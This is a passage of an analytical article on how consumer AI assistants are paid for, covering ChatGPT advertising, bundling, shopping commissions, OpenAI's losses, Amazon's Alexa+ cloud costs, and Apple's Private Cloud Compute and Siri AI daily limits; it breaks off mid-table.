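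Long reasoning can make an answer cost more than one ad view brings in. In Rijo's example, a 500-token answer from Gemini 4 Argon with 10,000 tokens of hidden reasoning cost about 11 cents at October's introductory price, so it would take four or five ad views to pay for it.

At 2.5 cents a view, OpenAI would have to show a free user 108 ads a year, or about two a week, to earn $2.70. Covering the whole $5.70 that a free user cost in 2025 would take 228 ads, or one for every eight answers if the person asks five questions a day. That seems like few ads compared with a page of search results. But revenue per view can vary, because advertisers can also pay by the click, as OpenAI announced this year, and most campaigns now bid for clicks or sales. If one viewer in 100 clicks and the advertiser pays $2.50 per click, 1,000 views earn $25. If only one in 400 clicks, they earn $6.25.

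The costs have also grown since 2025. Sacra gives a projection of $14.1 billion for inference this year. If free users still account for about 45 percent of that, they cost $6.3 billion, and advertising at its peak rate of $3 billion a year would cover a little under half. Actual advertising revenue for 2026 will be far lower, probably around $1 billion, because the run rate only reached $3 billion at the end of August.

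### Will the advertising money last?

Companies bid up the price of advertising around Cyber Monday, one of the busiest shopping days of the year. If the pace drops back to $2 billion in January, the income per free user falls to $1.80 a year. EconoTimes notes that nobody has yet confirmed whether the higher figure will last.

People also disagree about whether the ads work. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that advertising agencies were complaining on LinkedIn that they saw no results from ChatGPT ads, days before OpenAI announced its first billion dollars. OpenAI's announcement cites a shop that earned three dollars in sales for each dollar it spent, but OpenAI picked the example. The number of advertisers is better evidence. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that it rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000, though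 many of these may be small businesses trying the ads once.

Forecasts of advertising revenue vary widely. Sevilla and colleagues estimated in January that advertising could add $2 to $15 billion a year without any growth in users, and revenue is already in the low end of that range. MediaPost's *How Do You Top $100B In Ad Revenue* (2026) reports that analysts at NewStreet Research expect more than $100 billion within four years. Even if ChatGPT reaches the 2.75 billion weekly users that OpenAI is aiming for by 2030, that would require $36 per user, more than thirteen times today's figure. Advertisers also generally pay much more to reach people in rich countries, so a free user in Ohio probably supports several in countries where ads sell for little.

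### Advertising and trust

Sam Altman once called the idea of ads in ChatGPT "unsettling" and a "last resort" (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). Many users were angry when the ads arrived, and Anthropic mocked the decision in its Super Bowl commercials.

People tell an assistant things about their debts or health that they might not type into a shopping site. OpenAI chooses each ad from the current conversation and, depending on the country and the user's settings, from their other activity in ChatGPT. It labels ads, keeps them separate from the answers and says they don't influence what the model writes. Advertisers don't see the conversations. At the start of the ad test, OpenAI also promised not to put time spent in ChatGPT or revenue ahead of the user's experience, according to Search Engine Land.

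OpenAI (2026) reported that in the first weeks of its ad pilot, its measures of trust hadn't changed and few people dismissed the ads. These are the company's own unpublished measures, and the pilot was small. People who come to suspect that a mattress recommendation is sponsored may stop asking for recommendations without ever complaining, and that would take years to show up.

A ChatGPT Plus subscriber pays $240 a year, about as much as OpenAI earns from showing ads to 89 free users. If ads deterred one likely subscriber for every 89 people who saw them, OpenAI would gain nothing. Ads could also increase subscriptions, since some people will pay to get rid of them.

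Advertising is harder to include in voice answers. A screen can show a labeled box under the answer, but a speaker would have to read the advertisement aloud, and a person who asked for the weather would have to sit through it.

### Selling the assistant as part of something else

A company with other products can include the assistant in one of them, as Amazon does with its Prime membership. This can bring in more money than selling the products separately, because people differ in how much they value each one.

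Suppose a company sells online storage and an assistant to two customers. Ana would pay $8 a month for the storage and $2 for the assistant. Ben would pay $3 for the storage and $7 for the assistant. If the company sells the two separately, its best prices are $8 for the storage and $7 for the assistant, so Ana buys only storage, Ben buys only the assistant, and the company takes in $15. If it sells them as a $10 bundle, both customers buy it and the company takes in $20.

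With ordinary software, that would be the end of it. An assistant also costs money to run, and the bundle gives it to Ana, who hardly wants it. If c is the monthly cost of serving one assistant user and storage costs nothing:

- sold separately, the company keeps 15 − c
- sold as a bundle, it keeps 20 − 2c

The bundle is better as long as c is under $5. In practice Ana would use the assistant less than Ben and cost less to serve, which makes the bundle look even better. Five example answers a day cost about 3 cents a month at DeepSeek's rates, and a free ChatGPT user cost about 48 cents a month in 2025, so bundling an ordinary chat assistant is easy to justify. A heavy agent user could cost more than $5 within a few days at list prices, so bundles need usage limits for the same reason flat subscriptions do.

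The company can recover the cost by raising the price of the bundle or by attracting and keeping more customers. Suppose 100 million members each pay $100 a year, of which the company keeps $20 as profit. An assistant that costs $5.70 a year per member adds $570 million a year. A 6 percent price rise would cover that if few people cancel. Without a price rise, the company would need about 40 million members it would not otherwise have, each contributing $14.30 after the cost of their own use of the assistant. If the assistant cost 38 cents per member, the company would need only about two million.

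A company can subsidize a free assistant with money from another business without selling the two as a bundle. Google can pay for free Gemini answers with money from search advertising, partly to keep people from taking their searches elsewhere. Such a company can offer a free assistant at a loss for years, which makes it hard for an independent rival to charge for a similar one. Users of the free assistant depend on the other business staying profitable and on the company continuing to think that the assistant helps that business.

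OpenAI has no such business yet. It is developing devices to sell, including a smart speaker, and could release the first in spring 2027, according to The Decoder. It forecasts $1.5 billion from hardware and other new products in 2027 and $15 billion in 2030, a tenth of the $150 billion it expects from consumers that year.

### Chinese apps and the shopping commission

China's big consumer assistants rely heavily on cross-subsidy. ByteDance offers its Doubao assistant free and earns most of its money from advertising and shopping on its video apps. Tencent can pay for its assistant, Yuanbao, from games and its messaging app WeChat. DeepSeek gives its app away and charges developers for tokens. Moonshot also charges developers, and sells subscriptions to its Kimi assistant.

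Alibaba has gone furthest in connecting its assistant to sales. In January 2026 it linked its Qwen app to its shopping, food-delivery, payment and travel services, so people can order a meal inside the chat. If Alibaba kept 3 percent of a $15 order, it would earn 45 cents, enough to pay for about 2,100 example answers, or five a day for more than a year.

Commissions also suit agents better than ads do. A 30-step task that ends in an order costs between 1.3 and 3.1 cents at DeepSeek's rates. The 45-cent commission covers that many times over, while a single ad view may not cover it. But commissions only help when the task ends in a purchase, so they don't pay for help with homework or a letter to a landlord. They also give the company a reason to steer people toward sellers that pay it more.

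### Can the losses go on?

Zitron sees no way for OpenAI to become a sustainable business. As evidence, he cites losses that grow with revenue, the small share of users who pay, and the preference of OpenAI and its rivals for flattering measures such as weekly users and run rates. In the spring he wrote that ChatGPT's growth had stalled. He also calculated that OpenAI would lose $36.6 billion on its planned revenue of $30 billion if its first-quarter margin persisted.

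He was wrong about the number of users, which grew from about 905 million to 1.2 billion by December, but close on the losses. Over the first three quarters, the adjusted operating loss was about $28 billion on $22.4 billion of revenue. The loss was 125 percent of revenue, slightly worse than the ratio he started from.

Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei have both argued that each model earns back what it cost to develop, and that the company loses money only because it is already building a bigger one. Sevilla and colleagues tested this argument on everything OpenAI sold while GPT-5 was its main model, from August to December 2025.

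Revenue in those four months was about $6 billion. Inference cost $4 billion, staff $1 billion, marketing $0.5 billion and administration $0.2 billion. OpenAI roughly broke even before research costs, with estimates ranging from a 30 percent loss to a 10 percent profit, and made a loss after Microsoft took its share. The gross profit of $2 billion didn't cover the $5 billion OpenAI had spent on research in the four months before GPT-5's launch. At that pace, GPT-5 would have needed about ten months on sale to cover the research spending, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months.

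The audited accounts, published later, mostly support this analysis, except that research spending for 2025 was $19 billion, not the $15 billion Sevilla and colleagues had assumed. Spread evenly over the year, that makes $6.4 billion for the four months, so GPT-5 would have needed more than a year.

They nevertheless think it "very possible" that AI companies will become profitable. Investors accept early losses if a business is growing fast, and Uber lost $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year. Advertising and business customers could add tens of billions in revenue while each answer gets cheaper to produce. Epoch AI discloses commercial relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic, but its account of GPT-5 isn't flattering to either company.

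The comparison with Uber has become less convincing in one respect, because OpenAI's adjusted losses in the first nine months of 2026 nearly equaled Uber's over 14 years. Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses, is a stronger example for the optimists. In the third quarter it had revenue of $16.96 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 15 percent, though it still made an operating loss of $567 million with all expenses included. Dina notes that Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of them, so the gap between their revenues is somewhat smaller than it looks. Zitron has questioned Anthropic's figures too, and attributed an expected profit in the second quarter to a temporary discount on computing.

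Much of the dispute is about whether research is an investment or a running cost. If OpenAI could stop training new models for a year and keep its customers, most of its loss would disappear. But customers who pay $200 a month or run a company's software on the newest model can move to a rival within weeks, and the weak reception of GPT-6.2 seems to have stopped the growth in revenue. As long as that is true, research is closer to a running cost. Free users who ask about recipes are less demanding, but they account for the smaller part of the bill.

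OpenAI's forecasts have moved closer to Zitron's view. Early in 2026 it expected to burn $25 billion in cash this year and a net $179 billion from 2026 through 2030. By September the five-year forecast had risen to $278 billion, according to the Financial Times report that Sacra cites, and this week the 2026 forecast reached $45 billion. Forlini's source says OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet, which would last nearly three years at this year's rate. If the September forecast holds, OpenAI will need at least another $100 billion from investors or lenders by the end of 2030, and it is currently having trouble raising $20 billion.

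## What has it cost Amazon to rebuild Alexa?

Amazon has paid for a free assistant out of its other businesses since 2014. It sold Echo speakers cheaply, hoping that people would use them to shop.

### Cheap speakers and few orders

People bought the speakers in large numbers, some for as little as $29. They then mostly used them to set timers and check the weather, as Ars Technica's *Alexa's survival hinges on you buying more expensive Amazon devices* (2025) describes. These requests don't generate sales, but Amazon still pays for the servers that process them.

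The Wall Street Journal found in 2024 that Amazon's devices business lost more than $25 billion from 2017 to 2021, according to Roth in *Amazon's paid Alexa is coming to fill a $25 billion hole*. That loss, about $5 billion a year, includes Kindle readers and Fire TV as well as Alexa and the Echo. *The $25 Billion Miscalculation* (2025), a blog post about the unit, gives a projected loss of $10 billion in 2022 for Alexa alone. That is twice the whole unit's yearly average for the previous five years, so the figure may also cover more than Alexa.

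### From a planned fee to a Prime benefit

In 2024 Amazon planned to charge $5 to $10 a month for an Alexa built on a language model and keep the old version free, according to a Reuters report quoted by 9to5Mac. Early versions of the new Alexa used Amazon's own model and sometimes took six or seven seconds to respond, so Amazon turned to Anthropic's Claude.

In 2024, Amazon missed at least three target dates for announcing the new Alexa, according to internal documents obtained by Fortune (2024). Some employees said the assistant as a whole sometimes got worse when the music or home control teams tuned the model for their own purposes.

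Amazon (2025) announced Alexa+ on February 26, 2025, at $19.99 a month or free with Prime. Prime, which also includes free delivery and films, starts at about $15 a month in the US, so Alexa+ costs more on its own than with Prime. Hardly anyone has a reason to buy it separately, and the $19.99 price mostly makes Prime look like a better deal.

Amazon has since made Alexa+ available to more people. On August 19, 2026, it made the assistant free for anyone in the US with a Fire TV device, even without Prime (Moon, 2026, *Amazon's Alexa+ AI assistant is now free*). In Japan, Alexa+ started on October 29 as a free early version and will later cost 3,000 yen a month or be included with Prime (ケータイ Watch, 2026, *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料*).

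Alexa+ uses several models and what Amazon calls experts. Each expert combines software, instructions and connections to outside services to handle one kind of task, such as controlling the lights. (These are unrelated to the experts inside a mixture-of-experts model.) If somebody asks for a table for four on Friday, a model has to interpret the request, the reservations expert contacts a service such as OpenTable, and a model may then phrase the result. One spoken sentence can therefore need more than one call to a model.

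More than a million customers had access to Alexa+ by June 2025, and "tens of millions" could opt in by January 2026, according to TechCrunch's *Amazon says 97% of its devices can support Alexa+*. Everyone in the US and Canada can now use it. Amazon's latest figure, "hundreds of millions" of customers, is too vague to give a precise cost per user.

### Why a ten-year-old speaker can run it

Amazon says that 97 percent of the devices it has ever shipped can support Alexa+. Stuff lists the first two generations of the Echo among the exceptions. If the same share holds for the 600 million devices now in use, about 18 million of them can't support it.

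The share is so high because the models run in Amazon's data centers, and the speaker does the same job it did for the old Alexa. Running even a 3-billion-parameter model on the speakers themselves would mean replacing nearly all of them. Four more gigabytes of memory in each of 600 million devices would cost $48 billion at this autumn's prices, not counting a faster chip.

The upgrade brings in no money from hardware either. A speaker bought years ago for $29 now uses more computing for each request, and Amazon can't charge the owner more for the speaker.

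### The $1.7 billion projection

In 2026 Business Insider described internal documents in which Amazon projected about $1.7 billion in cloud costs for Alexa+ that year, nearly triple the 2025 cost. The cost per user was 60 percent above Amazon's target. The documents date from late 2025 to early 2026, according to TechNews' *亞馬遜重整 Alexa+ 架構，逐漸用自家模型取代 Anthropic Claude 以壓低 AI 支出* (2026). The projection therefore predates this autumn's cheaper models, which would lower the bill, and free access on Fire TV, which would raise it.

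The table divides the $1.7 billion by several possible numbers of users.

| Users sharing the bill | Cost per user per year | Cost per month | Share of the $19.99 price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | $34.00 | $2.83 | 14% |
| 100 million | $17.00 | $1.42 | 7% |
| 200 million | $8.50 | $0.71 | 3.5% |
| 300 million | $5.67 | $0.47 | 2.4% |
| 600 million (one per device) | $2.83 | $0.24 | 1.2% |

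The last row is a lower bound, because many homes have several devices and some sit unused. A customer who paid the full subscription price would be very profitable in any row, but almost everyone gets Alexa+ through Prime or Fire TV. With 300 million users, each would cost Amazon about as much as a free ChatGPT user cost OpenAI in 2025.

The 2025 bill, roughly $600 million, looks too high for the number of people who had Alexa+ that year. If an average of 10 million people used it, each cost $60. The total may include testing, spare machines or part of the old Alexa. If so, much of the bill is fixed, and the cost per user should fall as more people join.

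The cost per user also depends heavily on the model. A short spoken exchange might have 1,000 input tokens and 50 output tokens, enough for about twelve seconds of speech. Such an exchange costs $0.0025 at the current list price of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and $0.000125 at the price of Haiku 5.5. In the table's middle row, $8.50 would buy nine exchanges a day for a year on Sonnet or 186 on Haiku. Amazon's internal prices are surely different, and a real request probably carries more instructions. Still, a bill of this size is easy to reach if a mid-priced model answers most requests, but very hard to reach with a small one.

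### How Amazon plans to save

To meet its target with the same number of users, Amazon would have to cut the bill by 37.5 percent, to about $1.06 billion. According to TechNews, the documents describe cutting costs by sending fewer requests to Claude and more to Amazon's own models, caching, and giving fixed responses where a model isn't needed.

**Cheaper models.** The News International's *AI's new metric* (2026) describes Amazon's own models as weaker than Anthropic's but cheaper. If every exchange now ran on Sonnet at $0.0025, moving about 40 percent of them to a model at Haiku's price would be enough. Alexa+ already uses a mixture, so the share moved would have to be larger. Switching would also save less if the cheaper model often failed and people had to ask again. Peter Gostev of the model-testing company Arena AI raises this risk in the same article.

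Another Amazon team has made a similar switch. Strands Agents' *Amazon saves millions by replacing Sonnet 4.6 with Strands Decider* (2026) describes how two engineers replaced Claude with a small decision model in Amazon's huge internal ticketing system. Strands began at Amazon and is promoting its own tool. Sorting tickets is also a narrower job than holding a conversation, so the example is more relevant to the part of Alexa+ that decides which expert should handle a request than to the part that talks with users.

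**Caching** matters more for a speaker than for a chatbot because spoken replies are short. Input makes up 80 percent of the cost of the Sonnet exchange above. If 800 of the 1,000 input tokens were already in the cache, at a tenth of the normal price, the exchange would cost 58 percent less. That alone would more than meet the target, if Amazon wasn't already doing most of this caching.

Amazon can handle simple requests, such as setting a timer, with fixed responses as the old Alexa did, instead of running the model. Doing this for three requests in eight would meet the target if every request cost the same. Simple requests probably cost less than average, so Amazon would need to handle more of them this way, but timers and weather are a large part of what people ask Alexa. Fixed responses are also faster and can't include anything made up by the model.

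Amazon can also make the computing cheaper. Andy Jassy, its chief executive, told shareholders in April 2025 that chips were "the biggest culprit" in the high cost of AI, according to CRN's *Andy Jassy*. He said Amazon's own Trainium2 chip provided 30 to 40 percent more computing per dollar than rented machines with graphics chips. Work moved to Trainium2 would cost 23 to 29 percent less, which isn't enough by itself. Jassy also expected cheaper AI to increase total spending, as cheaper cloud computing had done.

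Amazon's new contract with Anthropic switches to charging by the token next year, which could raise Amazon's costs substantially, according to The Next Web's *Amazon seeks cheaper AI alternatives as Anthropic shifts to token-based pricing* (2026). Alexa for Shopping, the assistant in Amazon's store, relies on Claude. As an alternative, Amazon has looked at models from OpenAI, to which it committed $50 billion this year. Amazon is also one of Anthropic's biggest investors, and Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud, so part of what Amazon pays for Claude comes back to it.

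### Moonraker

Alexa+ can book a ride through Uber or buy a ticket through Ticketmaster. Moonraker, an unreleased project that Business Insider found in the planning documents, would let it carry out several linked actions from one request, such as booking a ride and texting a friend about it.

Amazon's planners called the Moonraker project the "highest cost" new initiative in Alexa+ and projected more than $100 million for graphics chips in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Amazon's secret 'Moonraker' project pushes Alexa into the AI-agent race*. They also raised the possibility of delaying the project or scaling it back. Engineers tested it on a Claude Sonnet model, and Amazon lined up hundreds of Nvidia chips to run it.

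At $2 an hour per chip, hundreds of chips can't account for the projected $100 million. Running 500 chips all year would cost about $9 million, and $100 million would pay for about 5,700. The projection was probably based on a release to customers during the year, or on much higher internal prices for computing.

At list prices, the 30-step weekend planner from earlier costs about 31 cents on a model priced like Sonnet. At that price, even $100 million would pay for only about 320 million such tasks, fewer than two a year for each of 200 million users. Booking a ride and sending a text message takes far fewer steps, and a cheaper model would also lower the cost. At DeepSeek's costs, $100 million would pay for 7.7 billion long tasks.

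Reliability could be as big a problem as cost. During early testing of Alexa+, one person said it had turned off a fish tank's filter and killed the fish. The risk of such errors grows with each extra step in a task, and a weaker, cheaper model would increase it.

Amazon declined to comment on Moonraker, but Android Authority's *Amazon's next Alexa upgrade could handle complex tasks* (2026) considers the company fully committed to Alexa.

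### Can Amazon's own models replace Claude?

The savings depend on having good in-house models, but on July 28, 2026, days after the news about Alexa's costs, Business Insider reported that Amazon was winding several of them down. According to PYMNTS's summary of the report, *Amazon Mounts AI Reorganization Following Layoffs*, Amazon had cut jobs in its AI division and closed a research lab. It was also phasing out most of its flagship Nova models, including the top-end Premier and Omni, Reel for video and Canvas for images. Employees said these were now in "keep the lights on" mode, meaning engineers maintain them for existing customers but no longer prioritize them.

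Amazon replied that it was still investing in and supporting Nova, that it generally keeps models running for a long time, and that it was working on a new generation of frontier models.

This weakens the Alexa plan less than it seems to. Alexa doesn't need a video generator on a speaker, or the largest Nova model to set a timer or answer a recipe question. The small models are the ones that save money, and none of the four that PYMNTS names is a small text model. A model in maintenance mode also costs no more to run than before. But it could fall behind, and Amazon would then have to move Alexa+ to a new model and tune it again for music, lights, shopping and everything else. Fortune's reporting from 2024 suggests that this goes wrong easily.

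Ergo, the replacement for Nova's top models, arrived on December 1. *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026) describes it as an open-weight model with 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active at a time. It is the first product of a model "production line" that Amazon began building about eleven months earlier. At $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, the short spoken exchange costs $0.00115 on Ergo, less than half the price on Sonnet but nine times the price on Haiku.

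Amazon is selling Ergo for coding and complex business work, and it is unclear whether Alexa+ will use it. Ergo looks better suited to Moonraker than to everyday chat. Amazon says Ergo writes more than 400 tokens a second on its Trainium3 chip, and that a version on a new chip system reaches 2,200. The weekend planner's 15,000 tokens would take about 38 seconds at the slower speed and 7 at the faster one. That difference matters to someone waiting at a speaker, but the extra speed would not make a simple answer, such as a weather forecast, more useful.

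### Earning the money back

Amazon can afford the bill. According to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026), Amazon's cloud division made $17.77 billion in operating income in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than ten times Alexa's projected cloud costs for the whole year. But heavy spending on AI infrastructure pushed Amazon's free cash flow to minus $42.4 billion over the twelve months to September, so products that lose money now get more attention.

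Amazon sold $19.64 billion of advertising in the third quarter, 11 percent more than a year earlier. At that pace, Alexa+ would have to raise advertising sales by just over 2 percent to cover $1.7 billion, if every extra dollar were profit. Spoken ads are awkward, so Amazon is more likely to earn this money on screens. It combined Rufus, its older shopping assistant, with Alexa+ to create Alexa for Shopping, according to *Introducing Alexa+, the next generation of Alexa*. The new assistant runs in the store's app and website, where people come to shop and Amazon already sells advertising.

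**Orders.** Jassy says people talk to Alexa+ twice as much as they did to the old Alexa and order three times as often. The extra talking raises Amazon's costs immediately. The extra orders are harder to value without knowing how many people placed before, and if there were very few, tripling them wouldn't bring in much. If Amazon earned 45 cents from each order, as in the earlier example of a $15 meal, a user who costs $8.50 a year would have to place 19 orders a year that they wouldn't otherwise have made to cover that cost.

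**Prime.** If Amazon makes $20 a year in profit from each member, as assumed in the earlier bundling example, Alexa+ would have to win or keep 85 million members to pay for itself, which is implausible for one benefit among many. Raising the price would be easier, since 71 cents more a month from each of 200 million members would cover the cost if nobody left. Free access on Fire TV makes both harder, because Americans with a Fire TV device no longer need Prime to get Alexa+.

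Amazon could cover more of Alexa+'s cloud costs by selling more expensive devices. *Introducing all-new Amazon Alexa Tablets* (Keith, 2026) presents three tablets with Alexa+ built in, starting at $229. If Amazon kept 20 percent of that price, it would earn about $46 per tablet, enough to pay for the owner's cloud costs for more than five years at $8.50 a year. A $29 speaker at the same margin would cover about eight months. But Alexa+ gives people with an old Echo little reason to buy a tablet, because nearly all of them can get it without buying anything.

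## How do Apple and Google divide the work between devices and servers?

Amazon runs nearly all of Alexa+ in its data centers because its speakers are too weak to run a language model. Apple and Google have phones, so they can run some jobs on the phone and the rest on servers. Apple earns most of its money from device buyers and Google from advertisers, and they recover their server costs in different ways.

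### Apple's three layers

Siri AI and the other Apple Intelligence features use five models. Apple built all five with Google and spreads them across three kinds of hardware.

| Where | Models | Hardware | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the device | AFM 3 Core, AFM 3 Core Advanced | The owner's phone, tablet or computer | Dictation, Siri's voice, short text tasks |
| Apple's servers | AFM 3 Cloud, ADM 3 Cloud | Apple's own chips | General server requests; making and editing pictures |
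| Google's data centers | AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Nvidia chips | Complex reasoning and tasks that use tools |

Apple uses the name Private Cloud Compute for both its own servers and the Google servers that handle some of its requests. These servers delete each request after answering it and run software that outside researchers can inspect. Apple introduced the system on its own chips in 2024 and extended it to Google Cloud in June 2026 for the most demanding tasks, as Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains. Apple's own servers keep running alongside Google's, according to InfoQ (2026).

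AFM 3 Cloud Pro looks only modestly better than AFM 3 Cloud. Apple's graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud to the 2025 server model on 64.7 percent of prompts and the older model on 8.7 percent. Their satisfaction with text answers was about 10 percent higher for AFM 3 Cloud Pro than for AFM 3 Cloud, and 14 percent higher for mathematics. Apple graded its own models, but if those figures are roughly right, it has little reason to send an ordinary question to the most expensive layer.

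### Who decides where a request goes

Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered Apple's software on a Mac and an iPhone to see how it routes requests between the device and a server. A background program receives the request from the app. A second program, the model manager, checks whether a local model can handle it, and if not, a third sends it to a server. The software doesn't show the user where a request was processed, and it has no setting that keeps all requests on the device.

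In 2025, a Mac ran some AI features itself and sent others to a server. It proofread and rewrote text locally, but used a server to summarize text or turn it into a list or table. The Mail app generated short inbox previews on the Mac and used a server for full summaries and suggested replies.

A rule like this needs no router model, so choosing adds no cost. However, it can't separate short, easy summaries from hard ones, and it works poorly for Siri AI, which accepts any request. *Apple Plans Paid Expanded Access for Heavier Siri AI Cloud Use* (Quintet, 2026) reports that Kevan Parekh, Apple's chief financial officer, has said only that Siri AI questions run both on the device and on servers and that the split is still at an early stage.

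Apple has also moved some work from devices to servers. In 2025 the Mac itself generated pictures, made custom emoji and removed unwanted objects from photos, according to Dittmar and colleagues. Apple now uses ADM 3 Cloud for pictures and emoji, and lists object removal as a server feature. The pictures are presumably better, but each one now takes time on a server that Apple pays for, and Apple has put daily limits on these tools.

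### Counting requests without knowing who sent them

To enforce a daily limit, a company has to count each customer's requests, but Apple promises not to link requests to people. It gets around this with single-use passes. Apple calls them one-time tokens, though they have nothing to do with the tokens of text that a model reads. In the system that Dittmar and colleagues studied, a request takes four steps:

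1. The device proves to an identity server that it may use the service and receives a credential.
2. The device sends the credential to a separate server and gets a batch of passes back. The message travels through another company's relay, which hides the device's internet address.
3. The device encrypts the request, attaches a pass and sends both through the relay.
4. A gateway checks the pass. A machine chosen at random then decrypts the request, answers it and deletes it.

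Apple keeps the steps separate with blind signatures, which let a server sign a pass without seeing it. The device multiplies the pass, m, by a disguise made from a random number r. The server signs the result with its secret key d:

(m × rᵉ)ᵈ = mᵈ × r (mod N)

Here e and N are the public half of the server's key. The device divides the server's reply by r to get mᵈ, a valid signature on a number the server never received. With toy numbers (N = 33, e = 3, d = 7), a pass m = 5 and a random number r = 2, the server receives 7 and returns 28. The device halves this to get 14, and anyone can check that 14³ leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. If the server later receives the pass 5 with the signature 14, it cannot link them to the device that sent 7.

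Dittmar and colleagues found that they could use the same pass between two and five times, and that passes from one Mac worked on another. This mattered little while Apple charged nobody, but it would matter if Apple sold larger allowances. Apple has released new models since these tests and may have fixed both problems.

Selling allowances also requires a server that can check which plan a customer pays for. According to IT之家's *iOS 27.3前瞻苹果AI限额* (2026), which relays an analysis of test software, the server that issues passes now has access to the user's identity and remaining allowance, but not to their requests. In the older design, that server couldn't identify anyone. Apple may have changed the system to support paid plans, or the analysis may have described two servers as one.

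### What privacy adds to the bill

Apple hasn't published the cost of private processing, but the system's design rules out some of the savings described earlier, the largest of which is probably prompt caching. If a server deletes everything after each reply and a randomly chosen server handles the next message, that server has to process the whole conversation again. Apple could still cache its own standing instructions, which are the same for every user.

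Caching saves little on short questions but could save a great deal on agent work, since it made the 30-step weekend planner about ten times cheaper. AFM 3 Cloud Pro is meant for agent work. Apple hasn't said whether a server may keep a user's cache until a long task is finished, which would recover most of the saving.

Running on Google's hardware adds work for Apple. Apple keeps a permanent public record of every Google machine in the system, checks components against security keys from at least two suppliers, and frequently restarts the shared model software. Because the software is shared, Apple can presumably still batch requests from different users, which is the most important saving.

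Apple also gives up a source of income. It says nobody, including Apple, can see the requests, so it can't choose advertisements based on a conversation as OpenAI does. Apple has to recover the cost from device buyers and subscribers.

### What Apple pays Google

In a joint statement on January 12, 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year collaboration to base Apple's next models on "Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" (Google, 2026). They said Apple Intelligence would continue to run on Apple devices and Private Cloud Compute. The statement did not include a price.

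Bloomberg Law's *Apple Nears Deal to Pay Google $1 Billion a Year* (2025) reports that Apple was planning to pay about $1 billion a year for a Google model with 1.2 trillion parameters, citing people with knowledge of the talks. Neither company has confirmed the fee or the size of the model. At four bits each, 1.2 trillion parameters would fill 600 gigabytes, about the memory of three Nvidia B200 chips.

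Apple used Google's models to train its own, but it doesn't put Google's own assistant on the iPhone. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Apple's whole family of models as distilled from unspecified Gemini models. MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* reports that Apple trained the cloud models on its own data and then refined them with data from Google's best models. Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, said "The amount of Google Assistant we use is none", according to MacDailyNews' *New Apple Foundation Models contain 'none' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026).

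Bloomberg described Apple's deal with Google as a payment for a model, which sounds like a licence. The Financial Times reported in January 2026 that it was a cloud computing contract that could bring Google several billion dollars over time. A $1 billion licence costs the same whether people ask Siri one question a day or twenty, while a cloud bill rises with every question.

The size of the payment doesn't show what it covers. Running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a somewhat larger model, on B200 chips costs about $0.0007 per example answer by SemiAnalysis' figures. At that cost, $1 billion would buy 1.4 trillion answers a year, so the payment could plausibly be a computing bill. It could also be a fee for the model, with computing charged separately. InfoQ notes that the companies haven't disclosed the financial terms or how much capacity Apple has reserved.

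**Where the model runs.** Private Cloud Compute will include Google's data centers as well as Apple's own, as became known in June. The January statement could be read to mean that everything would stay in Apple's. NVIDIA confirms that its Blackwell chips in Google Cloud now process requests for Apple, so at least part of the arrangement is a cloud contract, whatever the original payment was for.

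The Financial Times' total of "several billion" is compatible with Bloomberg's figure, since $1 billion a year would add up to that over several years. But if the $1 billion covers only the model, the computing costs extra.

$1 billion a year is 40 cents for each of Apple's 2.5 billion active devices. Most of those devices can't run Siri AI, though, and Apple doesn't publish how many can. It sells more than 230 million iPhones a year, so the supported models probably number about 500 million. Macs and iPads with recent chips might add another 200 million.

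| Annual payment to Google | Per active device (2.5 billion) | Per device able to use Siri AI (about 700 million) |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.40 | $1.43 |
| $3 billion | $1.20 | $4.29 |
| $5 billion | $2.00 | $7.14 |

Only the first row of the table is based on a report. Even the amount in the last row is small compared with the price of an iPhone. The reported $1 billion is a little over two days of Apple's profit in the holiday quarter of 2025, which was $42.1 billion according to MacRumors' *Apple Reports Record-Setting 1Q 2026 Results* (2026). In the other direction, Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Apple's browser, according to court documents in the US antitrust case against Google.

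The servers could cost Apple more than the model does. If each of the 700 million devices sent three requests a day to a server, Apple would answer about 770 billion requests a year. That would cost about $160 million at DeepSeek's chip cost of $0.00021 per request, about $600 million at four times that cost, and $3.4 billion at the $0.0044 that an average free ChatGPT prompt cost in 2025.

### Twenty requests a day

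Apple first mentioned daily limits in June, for pictures. At the end of July, Tim Cook, then chief executive, said there would be "some kind of upgrade possibilities" for people who wanted more, as MacRumors' *2TB iCloud+ Plan to Feature Another Key Benefit With iOS 27* (2026) reports. His successor, John Ternus, told investors on November 2 that the limits would apply to features that use server-side models.

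Two weeks later Apple published the plan, which takes effect with iOS 27.3. *Limits Coming to Apple Intelligence and Siri AI for Those Without iCloud+* (Hackett, 2026) reproduces it. Everyone with a supported device gets a free daily allowance. Apple calls it generous but doesn't disclose its size. Subscribers to iCloud+, Apple's paid storage service, get a multiple of the free allowance if their plan is 200 gigabytes or larger. When people use up their allowance, Siri AI stops taking "advanced requests" until the allowance resets. Setting a timer or creating a calendar event never counts toward it.

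The number leaked ten days later, when a technology blogger who posts as itspdfu found it in a test version of iOS 27.3. That version allows each device 20 passes a day for Siri AI, or 100 with the 2-terabyte plan. The free limit had been 320, according to *Siri AI daily limits could plunge by up to 94%* (Chawake, 2026). The table multiplies the leaked 20 by Apple's published multiples. The last column divides the plan's full price by the extra passes in a 30-day month, which assumes that the storage is worth nothing and the customer uses every pass.

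| Plan | Monthly price | Allowance | Passes a day | Price per extra pass |
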